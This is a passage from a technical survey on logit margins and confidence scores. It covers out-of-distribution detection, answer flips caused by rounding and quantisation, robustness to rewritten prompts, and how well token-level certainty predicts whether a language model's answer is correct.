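- The energy score is ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), a smooth version of the maximum. (Some papers use the opposite sign.)
- LogitGap, from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is the highest logit minus the average of all the others.

| Logits | Logit margin | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy | LogitGap |
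|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 4 | 4.23 | 2.5 |
| 4, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.69 | 4 | 4.37 | 1.5 |
| 14, 12.5, 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 14 | 14.23 | 2.5 |

The logit margin is the same in all three rows. The raised third logit in the second row makes the input look less familiar by LogitGap but slightly more familiar by energy. Maximum logit and energy also depend on the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the other scores. This level can carry information about familiarity, but it doesn't affect which class is predicted.

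Liang, Hou and colleagues based LogitGap on an observation about CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names. Familiar images tended to have a higher top logit and lower other logits than unfamiliar ones, although the average logit was often similar. The logits of the least likely classes overlapped heavily between the two groups, so a refined version averages the gap between the top logit and the others over only the N highest logits. With N = 2, this is the ordinary logit margin. The researchers chose N using at most 100 familiar images and artificial unfamiliar ones, made by blending the features of the familiar images and adding noise.

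In the LogitGap paper's experiments with CLIP, LogitGap outperformed confidence, maximum logit and energy. It also did well on conventionally trained classifiers. The paper also proves that LogitGap has no more false alarms than confidence when the softmax temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), which is 1,998 for 1,000 classes. At such temperatures confidence ranks inputs in almost the same order as LogitGap, so the experiments are better evidence for LogitGap than the proof is. Confidence ranks inputs like logit margin at very low temperatures and like LogitGap at very high ones, so the two scores are opposite extremes of the same family.

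Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs can be poor at finding ordinary errors. In Kalita and Singh's first group of models, the AUROC for errors was 0.804 for maximum logit and 0.784 for energy, compared with 0.876 for confidence. On photographs of scenes, the AUROC for energy fell to 0.686. Kalita and Singh attribute energy's weakness to the uncalibrated logit scale of these networks.

### Distances in feature space

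Another approach ignores the logits and measures how far an input's features lie from those of familiar data. The Mahalanobis distance does this in units of the data's own spread. If h is the feature vector, μ the average over familiar inputs and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

A deviation of 2 adds 4 to this sum in a direction where the familiar data have a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 where the standard deviation is 4. Many versions use a separate average for each class, which requires labels.

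*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares a version that uses one overall average and no labels with a more elaborate detector, ReSCOPED, across 59 pairings of a pretrained model with a task. ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion network to remove noise from familiar features, then uses the network to test whether the features near an input have a typical local structure. The table gives the AUROC for some of the harder tests. DINOv3 is a family of image models, and BERT and Qwen3 are language models.

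| Model and test | Mahalanobis distance | ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small, photographs of unknown classes | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| DINOv3 base, same photographs | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| DINOv3 large, same photographs | 0.887 | 0.882 |
| BERT, requests of an unknown type | 0.791 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, same requests | 0.903 | 0.900 |

Both detectors improved with better models, and the gap between them almost disappeared, so for the largest models the quality of the features matters more than the choice between the two. On easier tests, such as telling faces from house numbers, both detectors were already close to perfect.

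Barkley and colleagues did not test scores based on logits. Kalita and Singh compared two such scores, confidence and energy, with a Mahalanobis distance on 14 smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10. All three had an AUROC of about 0.89 for detecting photographs of house numbers. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training images, confidence and energy reached 0.853 and the distance only 0.801. The large DINOv3 model reached 0.970 on the same pair of data sets with the Mahalanobis distance, but because the networks differ, this is evidence that better features help, not that distances work better than logits.

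A score designed to detect novelty may be the worse choice for avoiding wrong answers of every kind, even when unknown classes are present. Liang, Peng and Sun mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with photographs of unknown classes and measured average risk at coverages up to 10%. The risk was 1.0% for the logit margin, 13.1% for confidence and 27.3% for energy. It was 1.2% for a score based on the distance between an input's logit vector and those of the nearest familiar examples. Over all coverages, this distance score did slightly better than the margin, with an average risk of 10.8% against 11.7%.

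## Does a small gap between tokens mean a language model's answer is unstable?

When the top two tokens have nearly equal logits, even a rounding error can change which one comes first, although in most near-ties the order stays the same. Small gaps also predict fairly well which answers will change when engineers compress a model. They are a less complete guide to the effects of rewriting a prompt, which can move the logits much further, often in a consistent direction. The experiments on noise and compression below use greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the top token, or compare scores directly, so random sampling does not cause the changes.

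### The 2ε rule

Suppose a disturbance moves no logit by more than ε. The top token's logit can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε, so the top token's lead shrinks by at most 2ε. The top token can therefore change only if

m ≤ 2ε,

where m is the logit margin before the disturbance. If "Paris" has a logit of 18 and "Lyon" has 17.2, the margin is 0.8, and no disturbance with ε below 0.4 can change the choice. A larger disturbance might change it, but doesn't have to.

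This rule depends only on the largest change in any single logit, while the flip inequality depends on the length of the whole displacement. The difference matters for language models because their vocabularies are large. If 100,000 logits each move by 0.01, the displacement has a length of about 3.2, and the flip inequality guarantees that the top token stays the same only if its margin is above about 4.5. Under the 2ε rule, a margin above 0.02 is enough.

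Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves a similar rule for probabilities. The total variation between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the top token changes, the probability gap between the old and new top tokens was at most twice the total variation before the change, because the old token's loss and the new token's gain must add up to at least that gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. With a total variation of 0.05, a token that leads by more than 0.10 remains the top token.

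### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Programs that serve many users process requests in batches, and the batch size can change this order. The same model can therefore produce slightly different logits for the same prompt.

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often this changes a token by running five models in batches of different sizes and comparing each output with a reference run that always adds numbers in the same order. They counted a step only if all earlier tokens agreed, because once a token differs, the two runs are continuing different texts. The token changed in 0.3% to 1.3% of the counted steps on three sets of mathematics and programming problems.

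Most of these changes were between nearly tied tokens. In four of the models, the token that lost first place still ranked second at least 94% of the time. The exception was a Qwen model trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In that model, the displaced token ranked second only 70% of the time and fell outside the top 50 about 10% of the time.

MarginGate checks only the steps where the margin is below a threshold, using a slower program to recompute them in the fixed order. If a recomputed token is different, MarginGate replaces the original token and the internal results that the model stored for that position. Earlier positions don't need repair, because their stored results showed no growing drift before the first changed token.

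The table gives the results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The threshold is the lowest one tested at which every output matched the reference. The last two columns give the running time added by MarginGate and by an existing method that checks every step.

| Model | Steps changed | Twice the largest logit movement measured | Threshold needed | Steps checked | Extra time | Extra time, checking every step |
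|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.36% | 1.0 | 1 | 4.9% | 9% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.48% | 1.8 | 4 | 18.6% | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.67% | 8.4 | 8 | 29.2% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.47% | 2.3 | 4 | 15.1% | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 1.16% | 7.8 | 16 | 49.5% | 85% | 72% |

Most low-margin steps did not need a check. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the program checked nearly 40 steps for every one that changed. For the model trained on DeepSeek-R1, selective checking was slower than checking everything, partly because the prototype restarts generation after each repair.

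In three of the five models, the threshold needed was about twice what the 2ε rule gives. The rule still holds, because it is based on the largest possible movement, and the researchers could only measure the largest movement in a sample. They also measured only the top 50 logits, so they may have missed some of the movements behind the stranger changes in the model trained on DeepSeek-R1. An engineer who sets a threshold this way therefore has a good estimate but no guarantee, and new kinds of prompt might need a higher threshold. Chu and colleagues applied the MATH500 thresholds to three other data sets, but there they compared only running times, not the share of identical outputs.

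*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) trains models with a penalty on margins below twice a measured noise level, to try to remove near-ties. Tokens then changed less often, but the largest margin at which a change could occur did not shrink. The paper also warns against comparing rates from different set-ups, because in one model rounding affected about 55% of steps at one sequence length and none at another.

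### From a changed token to a changed answer

Changing one token may only replace a word with a synonym, or it may change how a calculation proceeds. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) tested how often the final answer changes, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 3,380 questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Sending the same requests in a different order changed the text of 29% of the responses, but only 1.72% went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and overall accuracy barely changed. In one word problem, a setting that should only have saved time added one word halfway through the response, and the answer changed from the correct 26 to 13.

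Rane summarised each response by the 10th percentile of its token margins, the value that a tenth of its tokens fall below. This score predicted, with an AUROC of 0.89, which graded results would change. The tenth of questions with the lowest scores contained 70% of the changes that came from settings of this kind. The smallest margin in a response was a worse predictor, with an AUROC of 0.79, because it was zero for 38% of responses. A margin is zero when the top two tokens tie, which happens because the program rounds token scores coarsely. Almeida Felicio found exact ties for first place at a median of 1.16% of steps, and margins cannot rank these steps against each other.

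When Rane switched to routines that add in a fixed order, reordering the requests no longer changed any tokens. Storing the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 still changed 3.4% of the graded results, and storing its intermediate results in 8 bits changed 3.9%. The margin score predicted the changes from 8-bit storage less well (AUROC 0.78 under the default routines) because lower precision also changed answers with moderate margins.

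### Compression

Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, is the most common way to make a language model cheaper to run. Engineers usually check a quantised model by measuring its accuracy on standard tests. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that this check misses many changed answers, because about as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. They called these changes flips.

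Their explanation uses the probability gap between the two most probable answer options. The table gives results for one 4-bit method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Average gap, right answers | Average gap, wrong answers | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.715 | 0.493 | 12.8% | 19.9% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.720 | 0.435 | 8.7% | 16.9% |
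| Llama 2, 70B | 0.758 | 0.434 | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Yi, 6B | 0.720 | 0.363 | 10.3% | 23.9% |
| Yi, 34B | 0.824 | 0.469 | 6.0% | 19.4% |

Wrong answers had smaller gaps than right ones and changed more often. Suppose a model with the change rates of the largest Llama model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Compression changes 30 of the right answers and about 53 of the wrong ones. If a third of those 53 switch to the right option, as they would by chance with four options, the model gains about 18 right answers. Accuracy then falls by 1.2 percentage points, although 8.3% of the answers have changed. Dutta and colleagues note that more than a third usually switch to the right option, which makes the fall even smaller.

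These models are now old, but newer work has found the same pattern. Almeida Felicio compared 802 altered copies of 19 more recent models with the originals, feeding both versions the same text so that early changes couldn't build up. For small disturbances, the share of tokens that change is roughly

ρ · s / 2,

where ρ is the share of steps per unit of margin near zero and s is the average size of the change in the margin. If 6% of steps have margins between 0 and 1, spread evenly, and compression changes margins by 0.5 on average, then about 0.06 × 0.5 / 2 = 1.5% of tokens change. The division by 2 is there because only a change that shrinks the margin can cause a flip, and compression shrank margins about as often as it enlarged them. For each of five collections of text, the typical measured rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted one.

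Since ρ depends on the text as well as the model, the same compression can cause more flips on new data. For example, a model gives nearly all the probability to one token at most positions in a worked arithmetic problem, but spreads it more widely in ordinary prose. An engineer who measures flips only on arithmetic may therefore underestimate how often they occur in other text.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score responses so that engineers can compare them. It treats compression as random noise with standard deviation σ added to the margin m between two responses, which gives a flip probability of

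Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is 16% when m equals σ and 2.3% when m is twice σ. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, between 89% and 100% of flips had a margin below 2σ. How useful that limit is depends on how many comparisons fall below it. In three general language models that acted as judges, the shares were 33%, 55% and 90%, and 6.4%, 8.0% and 37.6% of judgements flipped. For the last model, a warning at 2σ would cover nearly every comparison. For the first, Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy rose by 0.07 points although more than 6% of its judgements had changed.

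When compression changes a choice made by a small margin, the model usually picks the runner-up token instead, so it tends to repeat mistakes that it already made sometimes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools. The compressed agents' failures closely matched those of the originals (correlation 0.97), and only 0.18% were new. One model tended to invent plausible names for tools that didn't exist, and compression strengthened this tendency.

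However, grading errors can inflate flip counts. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested whether reusing stored results from earlier requests changes answers to arithmetic problems. Automatic grading had marked many responses wrong only because of their format, which inflated the number of flips about fourfold. After correction, 20 flips remained, 13 favouring the stored results and 7 favouring recomputation.

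The number of flips also doesn't show how much harm they do. Almeida Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Both methods changed nearly the same share of tokens on arithmetic problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Rewritten questions

Rephrasing a question is a much larger change than a rounding error. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the margin on the original question predicts which correct answers become wrong when the question is rewritten. They used 500 MMLU questions, each with six published rewrites that made changes such as adding distracting information or altering the grammar. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, and 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions (8.1%) made its answer wrong. For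 Gemma 4 31B, the figure was 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

They used the labelled margin, computed over the answer options. It equals the ordinary logit margin on the questions they kept, because the model had already answered those correctly. However, selecting those questions required knowing the right answers. The results therefore show how well the margin predicts whether the model will stop answering a question correctly, not how well it predicts errors in general.

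The researchers also measured what happens inside the model. After each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for the last token of the prompt. The displacement D is the length of the difference between the lists for the original and the rewritten question. The growth G is the displacement at a later layer divided by the displacement at an earlier one. They used layers 52 and 54 of 64 in Qwen, and layers 38 and 45 of 60 in Gemma. A logistic regression then estimated the probability of losing the answer as the logistic function of

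b₀ − b₁M + b₂D + b₃G,

where M is the margin and the fitted weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are positive. The table gives the AUROC for predicting which correct answers were lost. For MMLU, the researchers tested each regression on questions and kinds of rewrite that it had not learned from. For ReClor, a test of logical reasoning about short texts, they applied the MMLU regression unchanged.

| Model and test | Margin alone | Margin, displacement and growth |
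|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 0.869 | 0.953 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU | 0.787 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3-32B, ReClor | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B, ReClor | Not reported | 0.934 |

On MMLU, the internal measurements predicted much better when added to the margin than the margin did alone, probably because they differ between rewrites of the same question, while the original margin is the same for every rewrite. Among 92 questions with both harmful and harmless rewrites, the combined score from displacement and growth was higher for the harmful rewrite in 81% of pairs.

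The combined score did not keep its advantage on ReClor, where the margin alone did better for Qwen. It also put the average risk there at 10%, when the true figure was 2.5%. Only 15 of Qwen's answers were lost on ReClor, so the comparison is imprecise, but it gives no reason to prefer the combined score on unfamiliar questions. A variant that used the final displacement instead of the growth reached 0.978, but the researchers chose it after seeing the first result. They had also picked the layers for the MMLU tests using the same MMLU data, which may have inflated those figures.

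The combined score also saves little computation. For Qwen, it requires running the rewritten question through 54 of the model's 64 layers, and running the last ten would reveal the new answer.

Some of the lost answers may also have been reasonable. In an AI-assisted check of 600 rewrites, more than half failed a strict standard because they might have changed the task. The score worked about equally well on the rewrites that passed and those that failed, with AUROCs of 0.953 and 0.961.

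### Direction and answer order

The effect of an internal change depends on its direction as well as its size. Hu and colleagues showed this by editing Qwen's internal state at layer 54. They split the change between the two layers into a part along the original displacement and a part at right angles to it. They kept the sizes of both parts but replaced the direction of the second part with one from a different rewrite of the same question. A direction from a harmless rewrite restored the correct answer in 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions. A direction from a harmful rewrite made 34% of the correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions.

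The harmful direction also depends on the order of the answer options. In a later experiment, the researchers gave Qwen new ReClor questions with the options in four different orders. They kept the 189 questions whose original version Qwen answered correctly in every order. Of the 538 rewrites of these questions, 32 caused a wrong answer in at least one order. Of these, 28 did so in only one order, three in two orders, one in three orders, and none in all four.

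When a rewrite makes the model fail, it therefore usually does so only in one particular order of the options, and the model can still answer the question in other orders. Someone who tests a rewrite with a single order could easily miss the failure, or wrongly conclude that the model can't understand the new wording.

### When prompt changes push in one direction

The noise from compression lowers margins about as often as it raises them. The effects of changes to a prompt may not balance out, because networks are not linear. For example, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero outputs 0 when its input is 0. If noise moves the input to 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average output rises to 0.5, even though the noise averages zero.

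Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call this average effect perturbation-induced bias. Suppose random changes to a prompt alter the margin by μ on average, with standard deviation s. A margin m survives with probability at least 1 − φ if

m ≥ −μ + s/√φ.

This simple condition follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average. (The paper also proves more elaborate versions.) With s = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, a margin of 1.6 is enough if the average change is zero. If the changes lower the margin by 1.5 on average, the condition requires a margin of 3.1. A margin of 2 therefore meets the condition only in the first case. If the changes follow a normal distribution, an answer with that margin flips about 0.003% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second.

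The margin and the spread s are not enough to tell the two cases apart. A small enough Lipschitz constant would limit the average change as well as the spread, but Zhou and colleagues note that some parts of a language model may not have one. Averaging the model's output over many altered prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because the bias remains in the average.

The researchers tested Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on classification tasks. They changed the layout of the prompts or added noise such as typing errors and invisible characters. They then trained a linear regression to predict the shift in each logit from the model's features, and subtracted the prediction. Fitting this correction requires original and altered prompts, but not the right answers. The table gives average results for layout changes. Accuracy is averaged over classes, and a certified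 question is one whose margin is large enough to guarantee the right answer on at least 90% of altered prompts.

| Model | Relative fall in accuracy from layout changes | Share of the fall recovered | Relative change in accuracy on original prompts | Certified before correction | Certified after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Olmo | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
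| Qwen | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% | 9.4% | 55.7% |

The results for Olmo and Qwen are good evidence that the layout changes introduced bias, because subtracting a predicted shift would have recovered little if the changes had only added balanced noise. Llama's results varied enormously between tasks. The researchers selected tasks on which altered prompts reduced accuracy, so the drops in the table are larger than one should expect on tasks in general. Even after the correction, the method certified fewer than half of the questions for two of the three models. Certifying a question with several possible answers also requires the true label.

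A simpler correction is to subtract the same constant from a logit for every question. On one two-class task, the researchers found a constant that improved both accuracy and stability in only two of six combinations of model and type of change. This fits with Hu and colleagues' finding that the harmful direction differs between inputs. Some of the push is predictable, but only by taking the question into account.

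### The Token Constraint Bound

The logit margin uses only two tokens and ignores how easily the model's internal state can change their scores. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a measure that uses the whole vocabulary. Their Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the final internal state can move before the list of token probabilities changes by more than a tolerance t. It is

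t / √( Σ_i p_i² ‖w_i − μ_w‖² ),

where p_i is the probability of token i, w_i is its weight vector in the last layer, and μ_w is the average of the weight vectors, weighted by probability. The bound is large when one token has nearly all the probability, or when the likely tokens have similar weight vectors.

Suppose only two tokens have any probability, their weight vectors are 1 apart, and t is 1, the value that Liu and colleagues use. The bound is 71 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 7.9 if they are 0.9 and 0.1. If they are equal, the bound is still 2.8, even though the slightest change can switch the top token. The bound limits the change in the probabilities as a whole, and only approximately, because it treats the network's response as linear. It doesn't guarantee that the top token will stay the same. The distance to the decision boundary in feature space shows exactly when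 the top token changes, and it is zero when the two probabilities are equal.

The bound can even rise as the model becomes less certain. If 100 tokens are equally likely and each weight vector is 0.5 from the average, the bound is 20, compared with 2.8 for the two-way tie. This explains why, across 309 varied prompts given to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the bound had a correlation of −0.40 with the logit margin and 0.95 with a measure of how many tokens share the probability. On 360 prompts chosen to make the model confident, the bound's correlation with the margin was 0.62. A high bound is therefore some evidence of a large margin when the model is confident, but not in general.

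Liu and colleagues also used the bound to improve prompts. Prompts chosen for both accuracy and a high bound had a worst-case accuracy of 65% under small changes, compared with 40% for prompts chosen to make the right answer as probable as possible. The test did not compare the bound with the logit margin, so it is unclear whether the bound, which is more complicated, is the better guide.

Neither measure shows whether a stable answer is correct. In one arithmetic problem, adding the clarification "7 days" to the question reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 0%, while the logit margin rose from 3.25 to 5.23 and the bound from 8.2 to 47.

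## Does a token margin show whether a language model's answer is true?

Token-level certainty tends to be lower when a language model's answer is wrong, but the difference is too small to show reliably whether a particular answer is true. A token margin measures how much higher the model scores one possible next token than another. This margin can be small because a true answer has several wordings, and it can be large when the answer is false. A long answer contains many tokens, so no single margin covers it. Token probabilities also tend to overstate accuracy, and corrections for this may fail in a new language, subject or task.

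### Tokens and answers

Suppose someone asks who wrote *Animal Farm*, and a model gives "George" and "Orwell" a probability of 0.45 each as the first token. The margin between them is zero, although the model names the right author with probability 0.9. Conversely, if a model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.9 and then splits that equally between "Smith" and "Levine", the first token has a large margin but each full name has a probability of only 0.45.

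*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answered wrongly because the right answer could be worded in several ways. The right answer was St Basil's Cathedral, and its possible first tokens had a combined probability of about 0.50, mostly divided between "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13) and "St" (0.12). The model chose "Mos", the start of "Moscow", which had a probability of 0.31, more than any other single token.

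The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and a hundred give 0.006. Engineers therefore often use the geometric mean per token, or its inverse, perplexity. But averaging hides low probabilities on the tokens that matter. If 99 tokens of an answer have a probability of 0.99 and the one that states a date has 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.978, compared with 0.99 if the date token also had 0.99.

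It is also hard to tell which token matters. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence answers from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and marked the token where the actual answer began in each sentence. This was the model's most uncertain token in only 20% of cases. Near that point, the probability of the generated token separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62.

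A token margin is also harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If it has written "so she has 42 left", it will give the final answer "42" with near certainty, whether or not the arithmetic was right. The margin on that last token mostly shows that the answer follows from the text before it. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) found that the probability of the final answer's tokens was a worse guide to correctness than the average token probability over the whole response.

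### Confident wrong answers

A hallucination is a fluent but false answer. Yeom and colleagues used 3,000 short factual questions to test whether Qwen and Llama models hallucinate only when they give the right answer almost no probability. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow requests.

The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer's possible first tokens had a combined probability of at least 0.2. Among instruction-tuned models, commitment failures rose from 16% of wrong answers in the smallest to 41% in Qwen with 72 billion parameters and 47% in Llama with 70 billion. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were commitment failures.

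These shares probably overstate how often a model favoured the right answer. In about four fifths of commitment failures, the first token matched the right answer but a later one was wrong, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Some or all of the probability on "Adam" may have been for "Adam Levine".

The remaining cases, in which the first token was already wrong, are easier to interpret. They made up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers from the instruction-tuned models. The table gives the average probability of the wrong token in these cases.

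| Models | Instruction-tuned, smallest | Instruction-tuned, largest | Base, smallest | Base, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B and 70B | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, 0.8B and 72B | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The wrong token's probability rose steadily with size in the instruction-tuned models and stayed near 0.3 in the base models. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the increase, and instruction tuning seems to be necessary for it. (The largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the smaller ones, so that comparison is less clean than the one for Llama.)

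"Confident" is relative here, because the right answer has a probability of at least 0.2 in all these cases. Ratios in the same study imply that the wrong token led the best right token by roughly 0.11 in the smallest instruction-tuned Llama model and 0.16 in the largest. A margin threshold could catch many of these errors. It would work less well on errors where the right answer has almost no probability, but this group excludes those.

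Yeom and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of different wordings before choosing an answer. This would have corrected the St Basil's Cathedral example, but it is less promising for large models. In the largest instruction-tuned Llama model, a single token accounted for 99% of the right answer's first-token probability on average, so including other wordings added almost nothing. The wrong token had about 1.45 times the right answer's combined probability, and in such cases the gap between answers is as misleading as the gap between tokens.

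The margins at later tokens may not reveal a wrong answer either. In many of the answers that began correctly, the first two tokens matched the right answer and the error came afterwards, as with "George Washington Carver" for George Washington. In models with at least 70 billion parameters, the entropy at the second token of these answers was 0.05 to 0.10, about the same as when one token has a probability of 98% to 99% and a single alternative has the rest.

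The study also reports an AUROC of 0.974 to 0.999 for separating right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the correct option as the score. Like the labelled margin, this score requires the right answer, so nobody can use it to detect errors in practice.

### Answers that lose at the last layer

A margin at the last layer doesn't show whether earlier layers contained evidence for a different answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such evidence in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions, in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They counted a question as a failure if the right answer's first token had a negative labelled margin against other tokens that contain letters or digits.

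For each failure, the researchers tried to read the right token from the middle layers. A method succeeded if that token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other birthplaces. The simplest method, which applies the model's own last layer to the earlier layers, succeeded for 23% to 42% of failures. A small trained network succeeded for 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for an identical network trained on random labels. The three methods tested often succeeded on different failures, and only 10% to 16% of failures were readable by all three.

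The researchers then edited the final internal state, increasing its component along the right token's weight vector to the level typical of the model's successful answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random edit of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Reducing support for the strongest rival instead worked in only 3% to 8%. Most failures in these models therefore involved too little support for the right token, not just an unusually strong competitor. The edit worked less often in five other Qwen models, correcting 47% to 85% of failures.

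This doesn't mean that the models were about to answer correctly. The edit uses the right answer, and it worked less often on failures that the researchers could read from the middle layers than on other failures with similar margins. When the models continued writing after the edit had corrected the first token, only 31% to 38% of their full answers were right.

Part of the wrong token's advantage doesn't depend on the question. In 67% to 82% of failures, the wrong token would also have beaten the right one if the model's final state had been its average over all the questions. This built-in preference was correlated with a token's frequency in ordinary text, but removing the direction associated with frequency made the right token win in only 2% to 5% of failures.

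(These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In an earlier version, the researchers had normalised the final state twice, which distorted several results.)

### Margins during written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing, its margins rise and fall from token to token. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested whether these movements predict a wrong final answer. Their instability score for step t is

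I_t = D_t + H_t,

where H_t is the entropy of the next-token probabilities and D_t measures how much those probabilities differ from the previous step's. The highest score in a response is its peak instability.

They also measured the margin, defined as the difference between the top two log-probabilities, at the peak and just before it. This equals the logit margin when the temperature is 1. The averages below are for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems.

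| Final answer | Margin just before the peak | Margin at the peak | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2.12 | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| Wrong | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

Responses that ended correctly had a larger drop and a smaller margin at their least stable step than responses that ended incorrectly, so a small margin does not always signal a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues think a sharp drop may mark a decisive revision, after which the model settles on a better solution.

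The evidence for this is limited. The 900 responses covered the same 300 problems under three settings, and only about 100 were correct. Responses were capped at 128 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. The same model solved 43% of the full test set in a separate run.

The timing of the peak may also matter. In another 100 responses, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter and 14% when it peaked in the second half. Only 14 responses peaked that late, and just two of them were correct.

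Peak instability predicted errors modestly but consistently in larger tests. Across six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.71 on school mathematics and 0.57 to 0.68 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Most of this predictive power came from ordinary uncertainty. In one comparison, the highest entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.650, the change between steps alone had 0.511, and their sum had 0.657.

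The relationship reversed on ReClor, the test of logical reasoning. The AUROC was 0.054, so the few right answers nearly always had higher peak instability than the wrong ones. This is an extreme case, because the model answered only about 8 of 300 questions correctly in the required format. But it shows that a model can be wrong even when its instability is low, and an engineer who selected stable answers on this test would have favored the wrong ones.

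### Ranking right and wrong answers

Zollo and colleagues compared several confidence scores on nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and three of factual or scientific questions. The table gives averages over 36 combinations of model and data set.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Responses per question in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.197 | 0.655 | 1 |
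| Token probabilities, final answer only | 0.296 | 0.622 | 1 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.268 | 0.635 | 2 |
| Score learned from agreement | 0.084 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Score learned from correct labels | 0.051 | 0.732 | 1 |
| Agreement among 100 responses | 0.090 | 0.836 | 100 |

An AUROC of 0.655 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but it is far below the roughly 0.9 that confidence reached on familiar photographs. Agreement among many responses ranks answers much better, partly because it compares whole answers and ignores differences in wording. But it takes a lot of compute and can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

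BASC, the method behind the fourth row, learns to predict the probability that a second response would agree with the first. Comparing two responses gives only a yes or a no, which is a poor estimate of that probability for a single question. But averaging these results over many questions with similar scores gives a good estimate of their average probability. BASC therefore needs no labels and can work with as few as two responses per calibration question, though the version in the table used five to learn the score. It then fits a non-decreasing curve that converts the score into a predicted rate of agreement. After calibration, it needs only one response per question.

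Agreement is not the same as correctness. For answers with confidence c,

|accuracy − c| ≤ |average agreement − c| + |accuracy − average agreement|.

BASC can reduce the first term on the right but cannot change the second. If a model repeats the same wrong answers 90% of the time, BASC tends to give them a confidence of about 0.9.

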